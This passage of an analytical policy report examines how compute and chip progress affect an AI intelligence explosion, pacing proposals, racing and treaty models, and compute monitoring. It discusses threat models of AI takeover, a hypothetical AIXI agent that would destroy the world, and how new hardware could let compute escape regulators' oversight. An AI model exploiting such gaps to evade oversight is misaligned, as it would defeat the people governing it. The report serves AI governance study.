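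The data are too limited to show which version is right. They cover only 27 firm-years, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute. If the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, especially the one based on frontier experiments. The optimistic estimate is also sensitive to the choice of sample and price measure. It falls to 1.49 when the sample starts in 2020, and to 0.89, just below the threshold, when compute prices are calculated another way. The pessimistic estimate has the better statistical argument. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of leading models should not have changed σ, but it changed σ a great deal.

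### Replies to the compute objection

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If an algorithmic advance let researchers train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. This helps as long as experiments of a fixed size stay informative. If researchers always need to test ideas on models close to the size of the best ones, better algorithms make the tests grow along with the models, and the number of useful tests stays the same.

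AI researchers could also learn more from each experiment by finding bugs beforehand, stopping a run as soon as its result is clear, and comparing each result with all earlier ones. They might be able to predict the results of large experiments from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, but it had already chosen the design. It is harder to predict whether a new idea will work at scale. For example, the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with model size.

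Finally, research could move towards methods that need less compute, such as better prompts and tools for existing models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that past algorithms may have favoured large training runs because compute was growing and developers had reason to look for methods that used it. An AI system told to improve itself on a fixed number of chips would have different incentives. On this view, cheap hardware influences which algorithms researchers find, and a shortage might lead them to ones that need less compute.

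These replies make it plausible that a shortage of compute would slow the software loop without stopping it. Laboratories could get a better answer by randomly giving teams different amounts of compute and comparing their progress, as Ho and Whitfill propose. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

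### Thorstad's objections to the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) doubts that rapid growth in machine intelligence could last, and criticises the idea that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad argues that a claim this extraordinary needs far more support than a few suggestive considerations.

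Past trends can be misleading because fast growth often levels off. In 1960, a well-known model fitted to the world's accelerating population growth predicted an infinite population by 2026, but growth slowed instead. A software explosion could also slow after a few doublings, and an equation with constant exponents would not predict the slowdown.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find, whether humans or AIs are looking, because the easy discoveries are made first. Drug companies got more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s.

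This point is sound, but it doesn't rule out acceleration, because the exponent β already accounts for it. Progress can still accelerate if research input grows fast enough to compensate. In the case of Moore's law, one of Thorstad's examples, research effort rose 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Each doubling of effort therefore still produced about five doublings of the transistor count. A technology with that ratio would improve faster and faster if it supplied its own researchers.

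His objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. By Amdahl's law, AI that speeds up nine-tenths of a process makes the whole at most ten times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI research, where they expect "growth spurts". For example, an AI system might rapidly improve the code that runs calculations on a chip, but if that code is already 50% efficient, its efficiency can at most double. Progress would then depend on parts of the research that AI had not learned to improve.

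Thorstad's objections are strongest against the idea of machines becoming thousands of times more intelligent than people. They are weaker against an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it, which only requires years of AI progress to happen in months. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that Davidson's most likely estimate in March 2025 was three years of progress in one year, with ten years of progress possible. Three years of progress at today's pace is about 12 doublings of effective compute, so a burst of that size would not require unlimited growth.

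### How close the software loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether the software loop had already become self-sustaining. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many AI tests and rises about 4.5 points with each doubling of effective compute. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research input had each been tripling every year, so each doubling of research input has come with a doubling of efficiency. Progress would therefore sustain itself if a 4.5-point gain doubled research productivity, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

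Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, which is probably too high. Compounded over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain in research productivity over those 16 points.

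The threshold is uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If that is right and research input still triples, the required gain falls to about 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. But research input may also have grown faster recently, which would raise the threshold again. In a research note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

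A second method in the paper gives a less favourable result. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems by a measure of the extent to which better models can replace additional copies. With the values that Cunningham and colleagues cite, based on a 2023 study, that share would have to be at least half to reach 15% per point. Laboratories do not publish this share. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. That would be $150,000 over a year of 250 working days, which is probably still small compared with the cost of experiments.

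### What the laboratories report

Companies' own figures show AI doing a rapidly growing share of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding agent, and each person produces eight times as much code. More code does not mean proportionally more progress, since an agent may write long programs for experiments that nobody would otherwise have thought worth running.

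Evidence about judgement is more relevant, because AI would get around a shortage of chips by choosing experiments well. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That is strong evidence that its researchers find the agents useful, but it measures research inputs rather than output.

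METR tested the output directly with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants made training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that each 1% speed-up took roughly 16 hours of human work, costing about $2,500. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a recent record. The models found some gains cheaply, but spending more than a few thousand dollars on a run brought little further improvement.

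*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low ones. The contest was a hard test because people had already made the easiest improvements. But an intelligence explosion would also have to continue after the easy improvements were gone, so the early plateau is evidence that the software loop was still weak. Newer models may get further before they plateau.

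### AI-assisted chip design

The chip-technology loop benefits from high returns to research. Eth and Davidson cite estimates that the price-performance of computing hardware has historically doubled about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, and that of graphics processors about five times. They warn that both figures may be too high, because manufacturing experience and larger factories also cut costs. Even half of either figure would be well above the threshold of 1. The loop is held back by the time each cycle takes.

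So far, AI has helped with particular steps in chip design. Google researchers reported in 2021 that a program trained by reinforcement learning could arrange the large blocks of a TPU in under six hours, a job that took engineers months. Google has used the method in several generations of TPU, but researchers at the University of California, San Diego, found in 2023 that older methods often did better in their tests. Google replied that the San Diego researchers, unlike Google, had not trained the program in advance. A later Google system, AlphaEvolve, simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. Whitfill and Wu note that it also found algorithms that cut language models' training time by 1%. These savings are useful but much too small to start an intelligence explosion.

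Faster design would shorten only part of a chip's development cycle. Suppose a new chip takes 24 months to design and check, four months to make and six months to test with customers, for a total of 34 months. If AI sped up design and checking tenfold, the cycle would still take 12.4 months. A hundredfold speedup would save only about two more months, because manufacturing and customer testing would still take ten.

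### What earlier hardware would change

Cheaper hardware could start the software loop earlier, with more chips and less efficient algorithms. For example, a tenfold hardware gain that arrives before AI can do its own research would bring that milestone forward by about ten months, if compute otherwise grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency triples each year regardless of hardware. With ten months less to improve, algorithms would be 2.5 times less efficient at the milestone than they would have been without the gain, but developers would have 2.5 times as much compute to make up for it.

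The two differences cancel out in the number of AI researchers the chips can run, but software still improves faster at first because more of the easy improvements remain. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.4, it improves about 45% faster. Developers also have 2.5 times as much compute for experiments, which would speed up research further if experiments are the bottleneck. The benefit from this extra compute disappears if they use it to train larger models that need correspondingly larger experiments.

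More chips also raise the maximum effective compute that an intelligence explosion can reach. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) includes the distance to the limits of software as one of its model's main parameters. Once AI researchers have found the best possible algorithms, only more compute can take them further. If they have 2.5 times as many operations to work with at that point, they get 2.5 times as much effective compute, or 1.3 extra doublings. But if developers would have got the same hardware a year later anyway, the extra chips only bring those doublings forward by a year.

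A hardware gain that arrives after the loop has started can have a larger effect on its speed. Ten times as much compute lets developers run ten times as many AI researchers at once. In the slowing run, with λ/β at 0.7, the sixth doubling of software would take about 134 days, or about 13 days with ten times the compute. Each later doubling would still take longer than the one before, because a one-time gain doesn't change λ or β.

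However, the gain has to arrive at the right time. If software progress accelerates, as in the run with a ratio of 3, the explosion is over in less than three months, and almost no hardware programme could time its product to arrive within that period. If software progress slows down, progress continues for years, and new chips have time to reach data centres. Funding for new hardware is therefore more likely to affect an intelligence explosion if software alone can't sustain one.

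Earlier funding could also shorten the parts of the chip cycle that AI can't. In the invented 34-month example, a shared test facility that cut customer testing from six months to three would shorten the cycle by 9% today. Once AI had made design ten times as fast, the same three-month saving would shorten the cycle by 24%. Investments like ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab, which has open test racks, could become more valuable in this way. The lab would also speed up the chip-technology loop for every developer with access to it, including any that were careless about safety.

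### When AI can finish the hardware research

AI systems that do research could also make today's grants matter less. Suppose a new kind of chip needs ten more years of work in 2026, and a grant saves three months of it. In 2030, AI systems arrive that can do theory, design and programming ten times as fast as people. Six years of work would be left then without the grant, and five years and nine months with it. More of the three-month lead would survive if more of the work had to happen in a laboratory or factory.

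| Remaining work that AI can speed up tenfold | Years left without the grant | Years left with it | Lead that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 5.75 | 3 months |
| Half | 3.3 | 3.16 | 7 weeks |
| All | 0.6 | 0.575 | 9 days |

During an intelligence explosion, a grant for a compiler or a theoretical design could lose nearly all its effect, because AI systems would soon have done the same work. Grants for physical work would keep more of their effect, because some measurements take a long time to collect. An AI system would need these measurements as much as a human engineer does, for example to learn whether a new material still works after five years of use.

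AI researchers might also revive spiking, thermodynamic and other chips that the hardware lottery has held back. If AI could write a good compiler for an unfamiliar chip and adapt existing models to it within weeks, investors would have less reason to avoid the design. A working device sitting in a university laboratory might then be more valuable than a detailed plan for a better one.

How much time a grant made now saves depends partly on when AI can do most research. If that happens by 2028, AI will help develop almost every photonic or analog chip planned for the 2030s, and the grant will save much less time than the project's original schedule suggests. If it happens in the 2040s, human researchers will have finished or abandoned most of today's projects first.

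## Slowing hardware on purpose

Faster chips help careless AI developers as much as careful ones, so some people would rather slow hardware down. How long this would delay advanced AI depends on spending. Suppose a milestone is five years away, with budgets growing 3.5-fold and price-performance improving by 49% each year. Halving the rate of price-performance improvement would delay the milestone by about eight months, and stopping improvement entirely would delay it by about 19 months. If budgets were flat and the milestone still five years away, halving the rate would add five years, and stopping improvement would put the milestone out of reach until budgets rose again. These figures assume that algorithmic progress slows in step with compute.

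### Grants and private investment

A government can stop its own hardware grants without anyone else's agreement. But investors, chip companies or other governments could replace the money, so the delay would be short unless few others fund the field. The effect would also come late, because even a good prototype takes years to reach large sales. Cutting grants in 2027 would hardly change how much compute developers have before the 2030s.

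Redirecting grants may slow hardware progress more than ending them. Ending a programme frees its chip designers, who are scarce, to join private projects. Paying the same people to build devices that monitor chips would keep them from working on faster processors.

Private investors have far more money, but they could slow a technology only if almost all of them refused to fund it. Each one who declines leaves a better deal for those who stay. If they all refused, a start-up that was nearly ready to sell its product could miss its launch date within a year or two. Investors who agreed to boycott a technology might also break competition law.

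Factories are harder for other investors to take over because few companies can afford them. Gwern's essay *Slowing Moore's Law* describes how Intel stopped building a factory in 2014 after completing about $1 billion of a project expected to cost more than $10 billion. Governments also help pay for factories. New York State reportedly gave $1 billion towards the first stage of a GlobalFoundries plant that cost at least $4.6 billion. If a state refused such a subsidy, the company might cancel the factory or build it in a country that offered one.

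### Chip factories as a weak point

Gwern asked whether governments could delay whole brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer. Emulation would need enormous amounts of compute and therefore better chips, which only a few very expensive factories can make. The same reasoning applies to any AI that depends on cheap compute.

Regulators could try to slow hardware progress by restricting chip research or production. If all chip research ended, manufacturers could still cut costs for a while, but the gains would soon run out. If research continued without large factories, engineers could make new chips only in small, expensive batches. Gwern considers factories the better target because there are so few. About 20 manufacturers could make chips at 130 nanometres, but only five could make them at 20 to 22 nanometres. Today only TSMC, Samsung and Intel compete to make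 the most advanced chips.

Gwern argues that regulation would slow progress even if it pushed the industry into smaller, scattered factories. Large factories exist because they are much cheaper per chip, so scattering production would itself raise prices and slow progress. Factories would also be hard to hide, since a modern plant can use around 60 megawatts of power and have clean rooms a quarter of a mile long.

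The claim that factory costs would keep soaring has held up less well. In 2004, an investor quoted by Gwern said that a factory cost $3 billion and that the price doubled every three years, which implies more than $200 billion by 2023. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2023) puts the cost at up to $20 billion, including research on the manufacturing process. Factories are still too expensive for most companies, but costs alone are unlikely to stop chip progress soon.

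Gwern's best evidence that lost production has lasting effects is the flooding in October 2011 of a region of Thailand with about a quarter of the world's hard-drive manufacturing capacity. Backblaze, an online backup company, had been paying about four cents per gigabyte and did not get that price again for two years. Gwern expected prices to resume their old rate of decline from the new, higher level, in which case a dollar would have bought 79 gigabytes by August 2014. It actually bought 33. The floods were probably not the only cause of the shortfall, since the two largest manufacturers were also absorbing other companies and customers were switching from desktop computers to tablets.

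Gwern thinks only governments could use this weak point, and that they would do it through regulation. Gwern is almost certain that no country will attack chip factories to delay AI, because the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop its nuclear programme, even though that danger was much clearer.

The history of nuclear weapons gives some hope that chips could be controlled peacefully. Many experts expected the weapons to spread widely, but Gwern counts only eight nuclear-armed states. However, almost every industry buys chips, while nuclear weapons have few civilian uses. Gwern concedes that slowing chip progress would raise the price of computing for poor countries and hold back economic growth, which would also cause deaths.

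### Export controls and agreements on hardware research

The governments of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could restrict the supply of advanced chips. The Dutch government, for example, has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019. A general limit on production would work quickly. Compute is growing fivefold a year, so one year after a complete halt in deliveries, developers would have a fifth of the compute they had expected.

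Export controls have much less effect on the world's total supply of chips. While demand exceeds supply, a chip that a Chinese company cannot buy goes to someone else. Controls also give the excluded country a reason to subsidise its own chip factories, although the long development of EUV lithography suggests it would need many years to catch up.

An agreement to slow hardware research would have the broadest effect. It would have to include China as well as the countries that already make advanced chips. In 2012, Gwern thought China very unlikely to join, because its government depended on economic growth and saw international agreements as tools of a system biased against it. Gwern expected some of this to change before 2040. Berglas, an early advocate, wanted to make it illegal to build faster processors, but he later stopped believing that anyone could effectively restrict hardware.

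Inspectors would have more trouble checking research than production, because engineers can design chips on ordinary computers. A treaty could allow research and limit only manufacturing, but countries would then accumulate designs that they could manufacture if they left. Any slowdown would also be delayed, because chips already in development would keep coming out for two or three years.

Such an agreement might win more support if it had other benefits. Tech Policy Press' *Putting speed limits on silicon chips* proposes a limit on the race to fit more transistors onto each chip. The limit is meant to save energy, reduce costs and let new companies into the market.

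### The overhang argument

Some people think that holding AI back is dangerous because of hardware overhang, a stock of computing power much larger than the first advanced AI needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe and reject this argument in If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument has four premises:

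1. Chips keep improving and accumulating even if developers hold back on AI.
2. The first advanced AI would then need only a small part of the available computing power.
3. Its owners could immediately run thousands of copies, or run it far faster than people can think.
4. People adapt better to a series of small changes than to one huge change.

So developers should build the most capable AI that each year's hardware allows. If they stopped training for three years while their compute grew fivefold a year, they would have 125 times as much at the end. An AI that would have needed all their compute before the pause could then run on less than 1% of it.

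Slowing hardware progress avoids this problem because the stock of computing power grows only if manufacturers keep making more and better chips. The argument therefore applies only to pausing training without limiting compute. An agreement that also held developers' compute constant would leave them no larger stock to exploit.

The argument also doesn't support funding new kinds of hardware. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that faster hardware progress can enlarge the overhang. If advanced AI needs only more compute, a better chip makes it arrive sooner and developers use the extra capacity at once, so the overhang doesn't grow. But if it needs a software breakthrough that will come in 2040, a tenfold hardware gain in 2033 lets developers run ten times as many copies of the AI when the breakthrough arrives, unless the same hardware would have come by 2040 anyway.

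If Anyone Builds It also disputes the claim that using all available hardware keeps change gradual. An AI that needs much of the world's computing power might still be clever enough to find far more efficient algorithms, and thousands of faster successors could follow. The machines used to train an AI can also run a great many copies of it once training ends, so some overhang exists however quickly developers proceed.

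The reply that matters most to Yudkowsky and Soares is about safety research. They think nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably care about what their designers want, and that finding out takes many steps, each building on the last. Building stronger systems as early as possible leaves less time for those steps. Researchers surely learn something from working with intermediate systems, but they don't necessarily learn fastest when those systems change as fast as possible.

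Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving quickly, and later pushed to build far more computing hardware. Yudkowsky and Soares say this showed the argument was an excuse. His behaviour is a reason to doubt his motives, but it does not make the argument's premises false.

### Calls for pacing in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. They wanted the option of gaining more time, and wrote that competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone.

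Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower frontier AI development in an essay on 12 September. Sam Altman agreed and Elon Musk was supportive, but Donald Trump was sceptical. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that policymakers around the world were struggling to agree on a response. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on the speed of development.

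Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January, to strengthen safeguards. Smaller research projects continued and would make up for part of the delay.

Amodei also asked for legislation. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a Chinese version of the same article, lists two ways his proposed law could slow the most capable models. It could limit the compute companies use to improve capabilities, or ban training and deployment above certain capability levels unless adequate safeguards are in place. He prefers the ban, and also wants companies to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

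OpenAI proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI did not say what role governments should play or what would happen to companies that broke the rules. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down.

These proposals restrict what developers do with compute but don't stop chips from improving. If the restrictions worked, hardware would continue to accumulate, which is the concern behind the overhang argument.

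### Why restraint by one company achieves little

Zvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic tries to set a good example while racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to race too. The economist Li Gan models this kind of competition in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), in which three companies each decide how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe caused by one would ruin all three, but the company that gets ahead has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

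The model covers the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and safety research gradually reduces the danger. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Both numbers are the AI Futures Project's judgements, which Gan uses as an example.

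A racing company will accept another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard by about 8.3 percentage points. Hazard here is the sum of the monthly danger, so it can exceed 100%. Under a common rule that maximised the three companies' joint payoff, a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough. Most of the difference, 7.5 points, comes from the fear of losing the prize. The rest arises because each company ignores the harm its speed does to the other two.

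| Who slows down | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company | 0.06%; rivals 35% | About 20 months for rivals | 57% |
| All three, by up to 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| All three, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In the model, if one company almost stops, its rivals slow only slightly, and the risk falls 27% as much as it would if the same rule bound every company. Anthropic's six-week delay is a far milder restraint than almost stopping. The White House Accord does not slow the race in the model at all, because every company still gains as much from speeding up.

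The percentages depend on Gan's assumptions. Gan chose the strength of competition so that companies would race at the assumed speed, and left out the money they earn from customers during the race. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule still reduces it to 3.8%, but the reduction is smaller. The finding that competitors gain from breaking a voluntary limit does not depend on the exact numbers. It would also apply to chip makers, since a firm that kept improving its chips would win customers from firms that stopped.

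### How long an agreement could last

Governments worry that restraint at home would let a rival take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American advances. It concludes that limits on American compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. A rough calculation supports this conclusion. If compute grows fivefold a year, halving it once sets developers back three to five months, depending on how much algorithmic progress relies on experiments.

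Both countries would be safer if they both held back, but each might cheat. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines how long a mutual pause could survive. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because copying gets less useful as the gap closes. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme would catch up faster the later it began. A programme started one year into the pause would need 8.6 months, and one started after two years would need 5.7.

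Monitoring has to meet two conditions. It must catch cheating often enough to make it unattractive, and it must not cost more than a country gains from cooperating:

ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w ≤ m ≤ (C − R)/η

Here m is the rate at which inspectors would detect a secret programme, w is the time left to respond and η is the cost of monitoring. C is what a country gets from cooperating, T from cheating without being stopped, and R from an open race. With Gan's values of C = 2.5, T = 3.2 and R = 1.0, and with η = 27, both conditions can hold only while w is at least 6.9 months. Catch-up time falls below 6.9 months after 18.9 months.

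| Assumption | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation never starts |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Cooperation never starts |

The payoffs are invented, so none of these dates is a forecast. The standard for deterrence is also low, since at the minimum level of monitoring a cheater would still escape detection long enough to succeed 68% of the time. The useful result is that growing compute can undermine an agreement even when both sides obey it.

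A better chip could suddenly do the same damage. If compute doubles every six months, a tenfold gain equals about 20 months of growth. A follower that got this gain at the start of the pause would need only about 6.6 months to catch up, and the agreement in the main example could not begin.

Slower hardware would give countries longer to cooperate. Under Gan's formula, two equal countries can cooperate for 12.4 months when a 12-month lead is decisive. If a hardware agreement stretched the doubling time of compute from six months to a year, they could cooperate for about 22 months. Slowing only the follower's hardware helps less. Halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3 months to its catch-up time, while halving the rate at which it copies the leader adds 2.9 months.

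### Using a pause for safety research

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a regulator can promise both a maximum monthly risk and a maximum delay. Its example limits the risk from each of three companies to about 1.6% a month and allows up to 12 months of delay, so the 18-month period can last at most 30 months.

Without any safety research, the final AI system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. Safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if developers use all their compute for it, so the total is about 17 months. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the work would take longer than the 30 months available, and no policy could keep both promises.

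Gan also describes a policy in which developers spend a year on safety research alone, then resume capability research on its original schedule. This works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed, and at that minimum the risk of catastrophe is 8%. Customers would get no service for the whole 30 months. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so a regulator could not tell in advance whether either promise was realistic.

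This plan relies on growing compute. After the year of safety research, developers have four times as much compute, so capability research can keep to the original schedule with 12.5% of it instead of 50%, leaving the rest for safety. If compute did not grow during that year, capability research would still need 50%. Slowing hardware could therefore make an agreement last longer but leave less compute for the safety research that the pause was meant to allow.

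### How new hardware could weaken oversight

Rules about compute are attractive partly because inspectors can detect large amounts of it. Advanced chips come from few suppliers, and big data centres use a great deal of electricity. New hardware could come from more suppliers and use less electricity, which would make large amounts of compute harder to detect.

Many photonic components are micrometres across, so they do not need the finest printing that EUV machines offer. ARIA lists less dependence on leading-edge factories as a benefit of its Scaling Compute programme. Less dependence would protect buyers if a war over Taiwan interrupted supplies, but it would also weaken any control that relied on ASML and a few chip makers. By Gwern's figures, a regulator who had to watch every manufacturer with 130-nanometre technology would be watching 20 instead of five.

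Older factories alone probably could not make a complete machine. A fast optical processor still needs digital control chips, converters and a lot of fast memory. Three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI systems use. Regulators could control those parts instead, at least until designers found a way to do without them.

Cheaper hardware would let more projects reach dangerous capabilities. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. At 10^18 operations per dollar, training at that scale costs $100 million, which few organisations can pay. With hardware a thousand times cheaper, as ARIA's teams hope to build, it would cost $100,000. Thousands of companies and universities could afford that, and inspectors would have to find them all. If the new machines also used a hundredth of the electricity, a project that now needs 50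 megawatts would need half a megawatt and could fit into an ordinary office building.

Regulators would also have to decide how to measure an analog chip's computation, since the chip may perform a huge number of imprecise operations or reach a result without separate operations. A limit written for digital chips could be too strict for some new machines and miss others.

Regulators could prepare for these problems, because new hardware would take years to spread. But even a moderate increase in the cost of monitoring could matter. In Gan's main example, doubling that cost would keep the two countries from cooperating at all.

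## Choosing which technology comes first

A funder who cannot delay advanced AI may still be able to influence which other technologies exist when it arrives. For example, cheap and reliable ways to monitor chips would make an agreement between rival countries easier to keep. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom named this strategy differential technological development: trying to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies.

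### Order and speed

Bostrom doubted that bans could stop a technology with large commercial potential, because the world has many independent governments and limited surveillance. His doubts applied mainly to technologies that need no rare materials or large factories. Advanced chips need large factories, so they may be easier to restrain. Bostrom thought people could more easily change how fast technologies develop, and possibly the order in which they arrive, than stop them altogether. In biotechnology, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to come before biological weapons.

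*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) defines the approach in terms of when technologies arrive relative to one another, and describes several kinds that reduce risk. Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself; an example would be a method for controlling an AI model's goals. Defensive technologies limit the harm without changing the dangerous technology, for example by repairing software before an AI can attack it. Substitutes offer similar benefits with less risk. As a precedent, the paper cites low-emission technology, which has advanced faster because people wanted to limit climate change.

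Speeding up all research would shorten the gaps between technologies without changing the order in which they arrive. Suppose that in 2026 a protective technology is four years away and a dangerous one is eight years away. If all research went twice as fast, they would arrive in 2028 and 2030, two years apart instead of four. Slowing all research down would lengthen the gap. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) adds that safety research and new laws take time, and that harms may be harder to reduce once a technology is widely used.

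*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes a case for general speed. In its model, large organisations can use the newest technology, while small groups are T years behind. If science advances by a fraction g each year, then

defensive capabilities / offensive capabilities = (s/o) × (1 + g)^T

Here, s and o measure how readily science produces defensive and offensive technology. With a ten-year lag, raising growth from 1.5% to 3% a year increases the ratio by about 16%. If AI gave small groups immediate access to half of the newer capabilities, the increase would be only about 7%. The model suits dangers from small groups, such as terrorists, but not a danger that starts in the most advanced laboratory, because nobody is ahead of that laboratory.

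Differential development works only if the order in which technologies arrive matters, funding can change that order, and the funder can tell which technology protects people. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that predicting a technology's effects and changing its timing are both sometimes possible. They describe the approach as one lens among several that cannot replace wider regulation.

Even a successful grant may not change which technology comes first. Suppose it brings a method for checking AI systems forward from 2035 to 2032. This changes the order only if dangerous AI arrives between those dates. If dangerous AI has a 5% chance of arriving in each year, the grant has a 15% chance of changing the order. If the same research also brings dangerous AI forward by a year, the method gains only two years relative to it, and the chance falls to 10%.

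### Bostrom's case against faster hardware

In 2002, Bostrom listed information technology among the technologies worth pursuing as vigorously as possible. He also wanted superintelligence early, because it could help with other dangers, for instance by shortening the time between the first destructive nanobots and adequate defences. By 2014, when he published *Superintelligence*, he had concluded that faster hardware progress was probably bad. *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's summary of part of chapter 14, gives his reasons.

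Faster hardware would make advanced AI arrive sooner and let developers build it with less understanding. Bostrom illustrated the second effect in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation) with AIXI, a mathematical model of an intelligent agent. With enough computing power, AIXI would be superintelligent and, as far as he could tell, would destroy the world. No physical computer could run it, but more hardware can also make up for a lack of insight in less extreme cases.

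Cheap hardware also helps small projects compete, and Bostrom thought such projects were less likely to be careful about safety. A larger hardware overhang would speed up the intelligence explosion, leaving less time to respond. He saw one advantage in a fast explosion, since it might leave a single authority in control instead of several rival powers.

Hardware has also brought benefits such as the internet, but Bostrom thought existing computers were good enough for many tools that help people communicate and deliberate. The summary includes Kenzi Amodei's objection that people in the 1960s could easily have thought the same.

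Later events support the concern about understanding. Developers discovered many of the abilities of language models by training larger models, and they still cannot explain much of what happens inside them. The concern matters less for a chip that reaches data centres after developers have learned to build advanced AI, because they no longer need hardware to make up for missing insight.

### Reasons to want AI sooner

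Delaying advanced AI also increases some risks. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes step risks from state risks. A step risk comes with a particular event, such as the arrival of superintelligent AI, and preparation can reduce it. A state risk, such as the risk of an asteroid strike, lasts as long as the world is exposed to it. While people prepare for AI, the cumulative state risk grows, and someone may develop another dangerous technology.

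Suppose AI's arrival carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and each year of delay lets safety researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk. Other dangers add 0.2 percentage points of risk a year until AI arrives and ends them. The first year of delay then lowers the risk from AI by 2 points, ten times the risk it adds from other dangers. Each further year helps less, and after 22 years, more delay raises the total risk. If the other dangers add a full point a year, this happens after seven years.

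These numbers are invented to illustrate what a hardware grant might do. The hypothetical $490 million programme would raise the total risk by about 0.03 points by bringing AI's expected arrival forward six days.

Bostrom's verdict on hardware is based on an impersonal view, which gives future people as much weight as those alive today. People alive today have more to gain from AI arriving sooner. About 60 million people, or 0.7% of the world's population, die each year. If AI would prevent all those deaths, delay in the example would benefit people alive today for only eight years instead of 22. According to the reading group's summary, this argument weakens if people alive today already have a reasonable chance of living very long lives, because they would then lose more in a catastrophe.

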